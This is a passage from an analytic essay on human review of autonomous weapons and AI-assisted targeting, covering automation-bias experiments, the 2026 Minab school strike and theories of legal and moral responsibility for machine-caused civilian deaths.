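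The finding that wrong advice misled cadets less often is more secure, although it rests on only 20 errors by cadets. The reason is unclear. Military training may have helped, but the comparison group, drawn from the public, took the survey in 2022, before AI tools became so common. That group also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who cannot tell two aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores but may not fully account for this difference between the groups. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and none was yet a serving officer.

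### What the aircraft task leaves out

Participants in both experiments had to answer before they saw any advice. The operator of an autonomous weapon would usually see the software's label at the same time as the picture, and so would have no first impression to defend, which could make automation bias stronger. A military could copy the experiments' procedure by hiding the label until the operator has named the vehicle, though this would use a few of the 14 seconds.

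The task also cannot reveal errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An operator makes this error if the weapon sends no alert about the minibus and the operator doesn't look. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the weapon's software could therefore make its operator less alert.

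The two experiments also involved no moral choice. Researchers can count mistakes in identifying aircraft because each one is either friendly or hostile, but there is no agreed answer to whether the weapon should strike beside the minibus. Kahn and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An operator with this tendency might call off the strike even when *p*, the chance that the launcher fires first, is so high that striking would lead to fewer expected deaths.

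### The cost of needless refusals

A person who can stop an attack will sometimes stop one that should have gone ahead. Suppose a weapon carries out 100 attacks on what its software identifies as missile launchers. In 99 of them the software is right, and each strike is expected to kill one civilian. In the other, the software has mistaken a minibus for a launcher, and the strike is expected to kill five. An operator who catches nine out of ten such mistakes saves 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 lives on average.

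If *p* is 0.3, each launcher that the operator needlessly spares leads to 3.6 expected deaths, 2.6 more than the strike would have caused. The operator's checks then cost more lives than they save if the share of sound attacks that the operator cancels is above

4.5 / (99 × 2.6) ≈ 1.7 per cent.

If the software made this mistake in 10 attacks out of 100, the threshold would be about 19 per cent. A human check is therefore most valuable when the software is poor. With very good software, an overcautious operator can do more harm than good, at least when sparing the target endangers other people. When sparing the target endangers nobody, a needless refusal causes no deaths, so the check can only save lives.

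### Patriot crews and the officers in Gaza

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. A wrong output from an automated aid set off a series of human and technical failures, and the established practice of relying on the automatic settings made these failures more likely. A crew that believes a missile is approaching has very little time and little to consult besides the screen.

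Rejecting a machine's correct output can be just as deadly as accepting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues write that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Reports from Gaza raised the concern that people were approving a machine's suggestions without properly checking them. Israeli forces have used a program called Lavender to search for suspected fighters. Responsible Statecraft relays a report by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that officers took only a few seconds to rubber-stamp a target. The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

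Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, also think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike under Israel's rules of engagement. More time would help officers who had only seconds. But if commanders had accepted a low standard of certainty, an officer with an hour could apply that standard correctly and still approve the same targets.

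### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on a school day. Reported American findings attribute the strike to US Tomahawk cruise missiles. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, Airwars, which records civilian casualties, quotes the Associated Press on the most carefully documented death toll. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 members of staff and five parents. It estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured.

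Iranian officials and media have given several other death tolls. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for a count of 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. The number of children in that count equals the top of Airwars' range for all deaths.

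People aimed the Tomahawk, a cruise missile, using wrong data; the missile did not select the school as its target. Judging by the reported findings, the strike was an accident rather than unavoidable harm. Planners thought the building belonged to a naval base, so nobody weighed the children's lives against a military gain. An up-to-date check could have spared them without endangering anyone else. The strike is therefore evidence about how well people review targets, not about autonomous weapons themselves. SIPRI (2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons from AI systems that support targeting decisions, though both affect the role people play. An accident can still break the law, and who should answer for this one is a separate question.

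### How the old data survived

The school had once been part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but by 2016 a fence divided the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, The New Arab reports. Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, says that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

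The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official targeting database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

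Officials may also have ignored a more direct warning. The New Arab relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

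Repeated reviews add little if they all depend on the same outdated record. In the earlier example, five officers who each missed half of the errors let only about 3 in 100 past, because they worked independently. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that all five are looking at the same old photograph, which shows no school. The chance that everyone misses the school becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

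Adding five more reviewers would lower this only to 0.30. One recent photograph would do more good.

### The dispute over AI's part

Many people at first suspected that AI was to blame for the school strike, partly because the US military was using it heavily. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working within Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said that AI mostly helped to identify moving or unknown targets. The compound in Minab was a fixed site and had probably been on a target list that Central Command built up over decades. People would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but unless they compared old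 and new images, they would have had little reason to doubt that it was military.

A later account gives AI a larger role. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a September Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The investigation lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline overstates the findings by naming only AI.

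Both accounts could be true. People made the original error years before the war, but fast software may have replaced some of the slower work that could have revealed it. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an American army corps that used Maven before 2026. With twenty people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. As a rough illustration, twenty people checking 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift could spend about 14 minutes of combined work on each, compared with 24 hours for two thousand people. The actual staffing on 28 February may have been quite different.

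It may be hard to establish what the software did. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Without better records, investigators cannot tell whether the software made a bad recommendation or a person made a bad decision about a good one.

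### The American inquiry and the September hearing

In early March, Reuters reported that an internal American investigation pointed to US forces. According to Ali and Stewart, President Trump then blamed Iran without giving evidence, but later said he did not know enough and would accept the inquiry's results. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began that month and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review.

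Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reports in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) that officials involved in the inquiry have since said the military knew within hours that it was responsible. The Pentagon had not released the review as of 20 September, so most of the public account comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or to defend it.

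On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep control. As AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, people have less time to intervene. The critics' concern extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

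Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for militaries to keep the speed and scale of such systems within the "cognitive capacities of users", which would address this problem. An army could measure this limit by adding targets with known errors to a practice list and seeing how many targets an officer can check in an hour before starting to miss the errors.

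### What a reviewer needs

The cases suggest that human review improves the outcome only if the person has enough time, some information from outside the machine or file under review, and real authority to refuse.

| Person | Time | Independent information | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadet in the experiment | 7 or 10 seconds for the first look | The aircraft's visible features | Yes |
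| Patriot crew, 2003 | Very little | Little beyond the screen | Yes, but practice favoured the automatic settings |
| Officer in Gaza | Disputed | Disputed | Within the standard that commanders had set |
| Reviewer of the Minab target | Normally a day or two | It existed, but not in the targeting database | Yes, though officials reportedly bypassed warnings |
| Operator in the minibus case | 14 seconds | A live picture of the road, but nothing about *p* | Can break off, but cannot approve five expected deaths |

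Another officer's approval of the Minab target would have made no difference if that officer had consulted the same database. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to get a new photograph or search for the site online. Even an officer with formal authority to reject any target may approve doubtful ones because superiors want the whole list ready by morning.

NATO's planners had all three when they called off the attacks on the Yugoslav convoy in 1999, though only after the first strikes.

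These cases don't show how often review works, because journalists and official inquiries study disasters and rarely hear about the targets that analysts remove from a list. The experiments measure how often people make mistakes, but on a much simpler task. An operator with 14 seconds could probably recognise a minibus, since cadets managed a harder identification in less time. But to decide what to do about it, the operator would need information about the launcher that isn't in the picture.

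### Whether machines alone would have done better

A fully automatic system that took its targets from the same database would have attacked the same school. In the Patriot accidents, the automated equipment was also wrong, so removing the crew would not have saved the aircraft. The Vincennes incident best supports relying on the machine, because the crew overruled its correct identification.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake in Minab, because it can compare satellite images and search far more documents than people can. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and an internet search would have found it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. This seems a sensible use of AI, though neither report includes a test on real target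 lists. Even if the software wrongly flagged one target in twenty, a list of 3,000 would produce only about 150 false alarms for staff to review.

But if CNN's sources are right, officials had already received a software warning that their intelligence was old. Another warning might also have failed to prevent the attack. A stronger design would lock an outdated target until someone recorded a fresh check. Either the operator or the machine could then block an attack, and neither could override the other's block. For a fixed site such as the base in Minab, the delay would usually matter little.

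In the missile launcher case, giving both the software and the operator a veto would help protect the people on the road but put the town at greater risk. If each needlessly refused 5 per cent of justified attacks, independently of the other, together they would stop almost 10 per cent, and some of the launchers spared would go on to fire.

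## Who answers for the harm

Suppose the weapon strikes the launcher and five people in the minibus die. Their relatives may ask who decided on the strike, whether anyone did wrong, and who will support the children of the dead. The answer to one of these questions can be "nobody" when the answers to the others are not, so it helps to separate four kinds of answerability.

| Kind | Who can owe it | What it depends on |
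|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | People | A wrong choice, made with enough knowledge and control to have chosen differently |
| Criminal guilt | People | A crime defined in law, committed with the required intent or knowledge |
| State responsibility | The state whose forces attacked | A breach of international law, even if no individual is guilty |
| Duty to explain and repair | Mainly the state and its armed forces | Having caused the harm, even lawfully |

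Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, quotes a 1928 judgment in which the Permanent Court of International Justice required states to wipe out the consequences of their illegal acts as far as possible. The Hague Convention of 1907 and Additional Protocol I also require states to pay compensation for violations of the rules of war. But all of these duties depend on a violation. If the people who planned and carried out the strike took every feasible precaution, and five deaths were not excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the launcher, then nobody committed a crime and the state owes no compensation under these rules.

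The relatives may still have a claim on the state. A driver who hits a child through no fault of their own should at least stop, help, and explain what happened. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, uses a definition of accountability that fits this duty: "the obligation to explain one's action to a forum". The state should give the relatives such an explanation whether or not the strike was lawful. At present the duty is mostly moral, and the relatives usually have no court in which to enforce it.

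### What a prosecutor must prove

The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the expected civilian harm would be *clearly* excessive in relation to the *overall* military advantage. Additional Protocol I's proportionality rule contains neither "clearly" nor "overall", so an attack can break that rule without being a crime under the statute. The statute lists this crime only for international wars.

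The court's Elements of Crimes, a document that helps judges interpret the statute, explains that the advantage may arise at a different time or place from the attack. A court could therefore count the later salvos prevented by destroying the launcher. The document also requires the accused to have made the value judgment themselves, and the court must assess that judgment on the information the accused had at the time. A commander who honestly thought five deaths acceptable may therefore escape conviction even if most other officers would have disagreed.

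The prosecutor would have a stronger case if the operator approved the strike after learning that the launcher had fired its last missile and its crew had abandoned it. But the crime is *launching* an attack, and it is uncertain whether an operator who only failed to press an abort button has launched one.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that this doctrine requires an underlying crime, and that a machine cannot have the mental state to commit one. Heller agrees, but notes that the doctrine still applies when a human subordinate uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there is no underlying crime and the doctrine does not apply, however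 careless the commander was.

Designers are further from the attack, but may know more about the weapon's faults. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer who tested the software knew about this weakness, but the officer who activated the weapon did not. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. That may be too optimistic, because aiding usually means helping someone else commit a crime, and the officer in this example committed none. The Rome Statute also requires helpers to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who keeps quiet about a fault may only have wanted to meet a deadline.

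Civil claims against companies need less proof than criminal charges. According to a post by the legal research project Rethinking SLIC, they don't require a guilty mind, whether the claim is for negligence or under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it wasn't at fault. But the philosopher Peter Asaro says in an article by the Future of Life Institute that "you don't really have liability in war". The US military could sue the supplier of a bad product, but he thinks victims are in a much weaker position.

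### Outdated data and the school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab shows how hard it is to apply these tests to an accident. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo points out that the school was not collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring base. Early findings indicated that the missile was aimed at the school itself. The crime of a clearly excessive attack therefore fits badly, because it concerns civilian deaths the attacker foresaw. Bo considers two other crimes, attacking civilians and launching an indiscriminate attack.

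Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Recent satellite images of the target showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. She thinks the failures were so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to argue that the people who chose it did not at least consciously accept the risk.

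Heller's account of the law is less favourable to a prosecutor. He writes that an honest mistake about the target, even a grossly negligent one, defeats a charge that depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness. A planner who trusted the database believed that the building belonged to a naval base. The planner could not have consciously accepted a risk without being aware of it.

Later reports that officials bypassed alerts about old intelligence could therefore matter a great deal. Someone who saw such an alert and dismissed it knew that the information might be wrong, unlike an analyst who never saw one. Even that might not be enough for criminal liability, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and recklessness is only sometimes sufficient under customary law. The United States has never joined the International Criminal Court, so a case there would also require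 Iran to accept the court's jurisdiction or the UN Security Council to refer the matter.

The case for state responsibility looks much stronger. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is part of customary law, so it binds the United States too. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by Natali Gbele, notes that journalists identified the school from public sources, which suggests that the armed forces could have too. Iran would have to show that American forces failed to make a check they could have made, but it would not have to prove which analyst was at fault.

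AI could make the facts harder to establish without changing the duty. Bo argues that planners' feeding outdated data into an AI system, or failing to set it up to require recent images, would itself have violated the duty of precaution. Gbele adds that calling the strike "human error" can hide the chain of collection, analysis and classification that led to the final decision. In her view, the duty to verify a target extends to the systems that produced the information about it.

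### The responsibility gap

In Minab, investigators can look for people who failed to correct a record or relied on it too readily. With a machine that learns, there may be no such person to find. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer gives the operator control of an ordinary machine by explaining in a manual what it will do. If the machine works as described, the operator answers for the results, and if it is defective, the manufacturer does.

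One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias would not blame the technician, who had too little control. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns from pictures which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the technician has given no bad command, and the programmer can truthfully say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars.

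Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Some machines learn by trial and error while in use, so they inevitably make mistakes, even without a defect. Matthias thought society would have to face the gap, since giving up these machines was unrealistic.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew the opposite conclusion. He imagines an aircraft with a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and a machine that learns can make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander who sent the aircraft accepted some risk, as an artillery officer does when a shell may land off target. But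 the more the machine itself chooses the targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are not mature enough to bear the blame. He thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because it would be unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

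Sparrow's argument depends on the weapon having more independence than the one in the minibus case has. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time were like other long-range weapons that may go wrong. A weapon with a fixed limit of one civilian near the launcher does not choose its own ends. But there could be a gap in responsibility if the weapon kept learning in the field. After encountering several minibuses carrying soldiers, it might begin to treat all minibuses as military, although nothing in its tests had suggested that it would. The people who made and used it might then have had no reason to expect the next strike.

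Armed forces can prevent that particular gap by testing every update before use and stopping the weapon from learning during missions. If they choose not to, they knowingly accept the weapon's unpredictability.

### Accepting the risk in advance

Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer to hold the commander who deploys a weapon responsible for the consequences. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens develop a version of this idea that they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machines do.

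If a general agreed in advance to answer for every strike, the relatives would have someone to question, and the general might demand better tests. It would also weaken Sparrow's charge of unfairness, because the general would have volunteered. But a promise cannot create criminal guilt. A court would still have to ask what the general knew and intended, and most people would think it wrong to imprison someone for a death they could not have foreseen, even if they had agreed to it. Accepting responsibility in advance works best for the duty to explain the harm and repair it.

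### Heller's comparison with soldiers

Heller objects that critics of autonomous weapons overlook how often nobody is criminally responsible for what soldiers do. In one example, a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot, expecting only a few civilians to be there. Dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. No court could convict the soldier, even though the missile has no autonomy. The case is almost the same as that of the minibus. A court also could not convict a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank.

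He concludes that a gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists. He also thinks critics exaggerate the "many hands" problem, in which each person involved can blame another. The more people who worked on the weapon, the more likely it is that at least one of them knew about the danger. And an operator who has already seen a weapon behave unpredictably can hardly claim ignorance when it happens again.

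This is a convincing account of criminal law, but it does not fully answer Sparrow. A soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a tank can tell an inquiry what they saw and why they fired, and can apologise. The victims' relatives may get an explanation even though nobody goes to prison. When a learning machine makes the same mistake, people may be unable to explain why it fired. Better records would reduce this difference, especially for weapons that follow explicit rules.

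### Miller's joint responsibility

The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that autonomous weapons may leave a legal gap in responsibility, but not a moral one. In his view, politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew it was unpredictable share that responsibility.

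Miller bases this on an account of joint action. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study pictures from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each does a different job, but they share the aim of killing the man only if he is planting a bomb. Each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. Miller distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy, so people can be jointly responsible for a good result or for a justified one.

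Armed forces can build this responsibility into people's jobs. An officer whose written duties include checking the age of target data is accountable if nobody checks it. Miller would allow discipline, civil penalties and in some cases criminal punishment for serious failures, with commanders usually facing heavier penalties than their subordinates. He would even consider making a military unit criminally liable, including members who failed to stop or report what others were doing.

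His proposal suits distributed control well because it uses each person's role to determine what they must answer for. It works only if the duties are clear before the attack. Holding everyone jointly responsible afterwards could punish an analyst whose work was careful, or spread the blame so widely that nobody feels responsible. Miller's distinction between each person's contribution and the shared outcome helps with this, but an inquiry would still have to establish what each person contributed.

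### When less harm means less justice

Even a well-designed institution may have to choose between reducing deaths and being able to punish those who cause them. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill 10 civilians in a thousand attacks, and that courts can punish someone for 3 of those deaths, leaving 7 unpunished. An autonomous weapon wrongly kills 4 civilians in the same number of attacks, and nobody can be punished for those deaths. The number of unpunished deaths falls from 7 to 4, and Heller's test favours the weapon, even though the share of deaths that go unpunished rises from 70 to 100 per cent.

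The choice is harder if the weapon wrongly kills 8 people. That is two fewer deaths than with soldiers, but one more goes unpunished. Punishing wrongdoers has some value of its own, because it recognises that they had no right to do what they did. But it would be perverse to let two more people die so that courts could convict someone, because rights matter first for protecting people from harm and only second for justifying a remedy.

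There are still reasons to worry about lost accountability. If commanders learn that nobody will face punishment, they may take more risks, and the number of deaths may rise above 8. The people who die may also be different from those whom soldiers would have killed, so some families would lose someone because of the change of weapon. These families could reasonably ask for compensation. A state can owe it even if no culprit is found, either because its weapon caused the harm or because it benefited from the attack.

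### Compensation without fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed a way to provide such payments in *War Torts*. She warned that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She argued that without wilful action, no one "can--or should--be held criminally liable". She would instead make states answerable through what she calls war torts, named after tort law, under which people pay for harm they cause.

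Crootof's later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), extends the idea to every kind of weapon. States would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, and prosecutors could still pursue war crimes. This would cover the farmer beside the ammunition dump, the people in the minibus and the children in Minab, although the law treats their deaths differently. Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* notes that neither international criminal law nor the law of state responsibility currently gives individual victims a right to compensation.

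Crootof also expects the cost to give states a reason to reduce civilian harm. A government that pays for every bystander its weapons kill has more reason to buy a reliable radio link. But in a case like the minibus, payment could distort the choice. If *p*, the chance that the launcher fires first, is high, breaking off leads to more expected deaths than striking. The attacking state would pay for the deaths in the minibus, while the launcher's side should pay for those in the town, so a government that considered only its own payments would still break off. That effect may be small, since governments usually have stronger reasons than money to protect a town.

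Payment does not punish anyone, but Crootof does not offer it as a substitute for punishment. A more serious problem is that powerful states would have to agree to pay. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) observes that states already create special institutions for particular crises, such as a proposed claims commission for Ukraine, but these help only some victims. A government could also act alone. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* suggests a scheme modelled on one that has covered American military contractors since the Second World War. The scheme would pay any civilian harmed by the state's operations and make the cost of war more visible.

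### Three endings to the minibus case

#### The operator approves the strike

Suppose the general had authorised the operator to accept up to five expected deaths. The operator sees the minibus, reads the staff's estimate of *p* and approves the strike within the 14 usable seconds.

Miller treats an operator's power to override a weapon as a full safeguard only if the operator has enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable moral judgment. Fourteen seconds is probably enough to recognise a minibus, so the operator answers for striking despite knowing it was there. But the operator could not check *p*, so the intelligence staff answer for that estimate. The general answers for deciding in advance that such a launcher could be worth five lives.

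The strike was probably not a crime, because five deaths are unlikely to be clearly excessive if the launcher was about to fire on a town. The state may still have breached its duty of precaution if the weapon could have circled for two minutes at little risk and nobody had planned for it to do so. In either case, the state should explain the strike to the relatives, preferably through the general rather than the operator. If the general had given no such authority, the operator would have exceeded their orders and might face military discipline, but that alone would not make the strike a war crime.

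#### The link fails and a default decides

Suppose the operator never receives the alert, and the weapon's default is to strike unless someone objects. The operator has no control over the outcome and is no more to blame than Matthias's technician on Earth. Moral responsibility falls instead on whoever chose the default and on the commanders who used the weapon on that road. If they expected to lose the link to the operator in three attacks out of ten, they cannot claim that the failure was unforeseen.

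Miller discusses a very similar case, in which a single attacker threatens massive loss of civilian life, other civilians are nearby, and people have no time to judge reliably whether to override the weapon. He thinks using the weapon might be justified, depending on what is at stake, and that the commanders who jointly decided to deploy it must answer for the result. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override. Nobody can override a weapon while its communications link is down, so his view also gives commanders a reason to avoid using one where they expect jamming.

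A conviction is unlikely, since the person who chose the default did not know about this minibus. But choosing to strike by default on a road with civilian traffic could breach the duty of precaution, and the state would then owe reparation even if no individual was guilty.

If the default was to break off the attack, and the launcher then fires on the town, the launcher's crew and their commanders are mainly responsible. They may have committed the war crime of attacking civilians. The state that broke off has violated no rule, though the people of the town could still fairly ask why it chose that default.

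#### The commander's limit allowed the strike

In the last version, the commander sets a limit of five expected deaths, with the general's permission. The weapon detects the minibus, estimates five deaths and strikes. Nobody approved this particular attack, but there is no responsibility gap, because the strike was within the limit they set. The commander and the general cannot claim that such a strike was unforeseen, since they wrote a rule for it.

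Criminal guilt is harder to establish than moral responsibility. The Rome Statute requires knowledge that the attack *would* cause clearly excessive harm, and a commander who allows up to five deaths does not necessarily know that five people will die. The evidence would be much stronger if the commander had allowed up to fifty deaths in an attack on one launcher, knowing that it stood beside a crowded market.

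The launcher might also have fired all its missiles while the weapon was in flight. The five people would then have died for very little, but there would still be no crime if the commander did not know the launcher was empty. An inquiry should ask why the limit did not depend on whether the launcher was still dangerous.

### The last person to touch the system

In the version where the operator approves the strike, the weapon's log may show only one human action, a button press a few seconds before five people died. An inquiry could easily stop there. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the system and the organisation behind it, even though that person had little control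 over what went wrong. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner.

A rule that a person must approve each attack can increase this danger. A government might give an operator too little time and poor information, then point to the operator's approval when civilians die. The rule would then provide someone to blame without protecting anyone on the road. Miller's requirement that operators have enough time and information is a useful safeguard, because an operator without them is not really in a position to decide.

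The opposite danger is that everyone involved points to the system as a whole. Distributed control makes this easier, since an attack may depend on dozens of people who each saw only part of it. If a military relies on that arrangement to show that people control its weapons, it should also be able to show what each of them decided. For the minibus, it would need to keep a record of

- who estimated *p*, when, and from which reports
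- who chose the limit on civilian deaths and the default for a lost link, and what they knew about traffic on the road
- who dismissed any warnings about the weapon or the data
- how many other weapons the operator was supervising at the time.

The last item could show that staffing was at fault. An operator with one alert and 14 seconds is in a very different position from one with three alerts at once, but the log of the button press would look the same.

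An inquiry should therefore start with decisions made well before the launch, by the people who bought and tested the weapon and wrote its rules. Civil aviation is a useful model because it separates investigating the cause of a crash from assigning blame, so pilots and engineers have less reason to hide mistakes. Prosecutors could still investigate separately where there is evidence of a crime.

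Secrecy will limit what a state can publish, especially during a war. The state may have good reason to conceal how it located the launcher or how its radio link works. It could still tell the relatives whether anyone knew the minibus was there, what the attack was meant to prevent, and which officer had authority to accept the deaths. Nearly seven months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not released its review, so the families there had not been given even that much of an official account.
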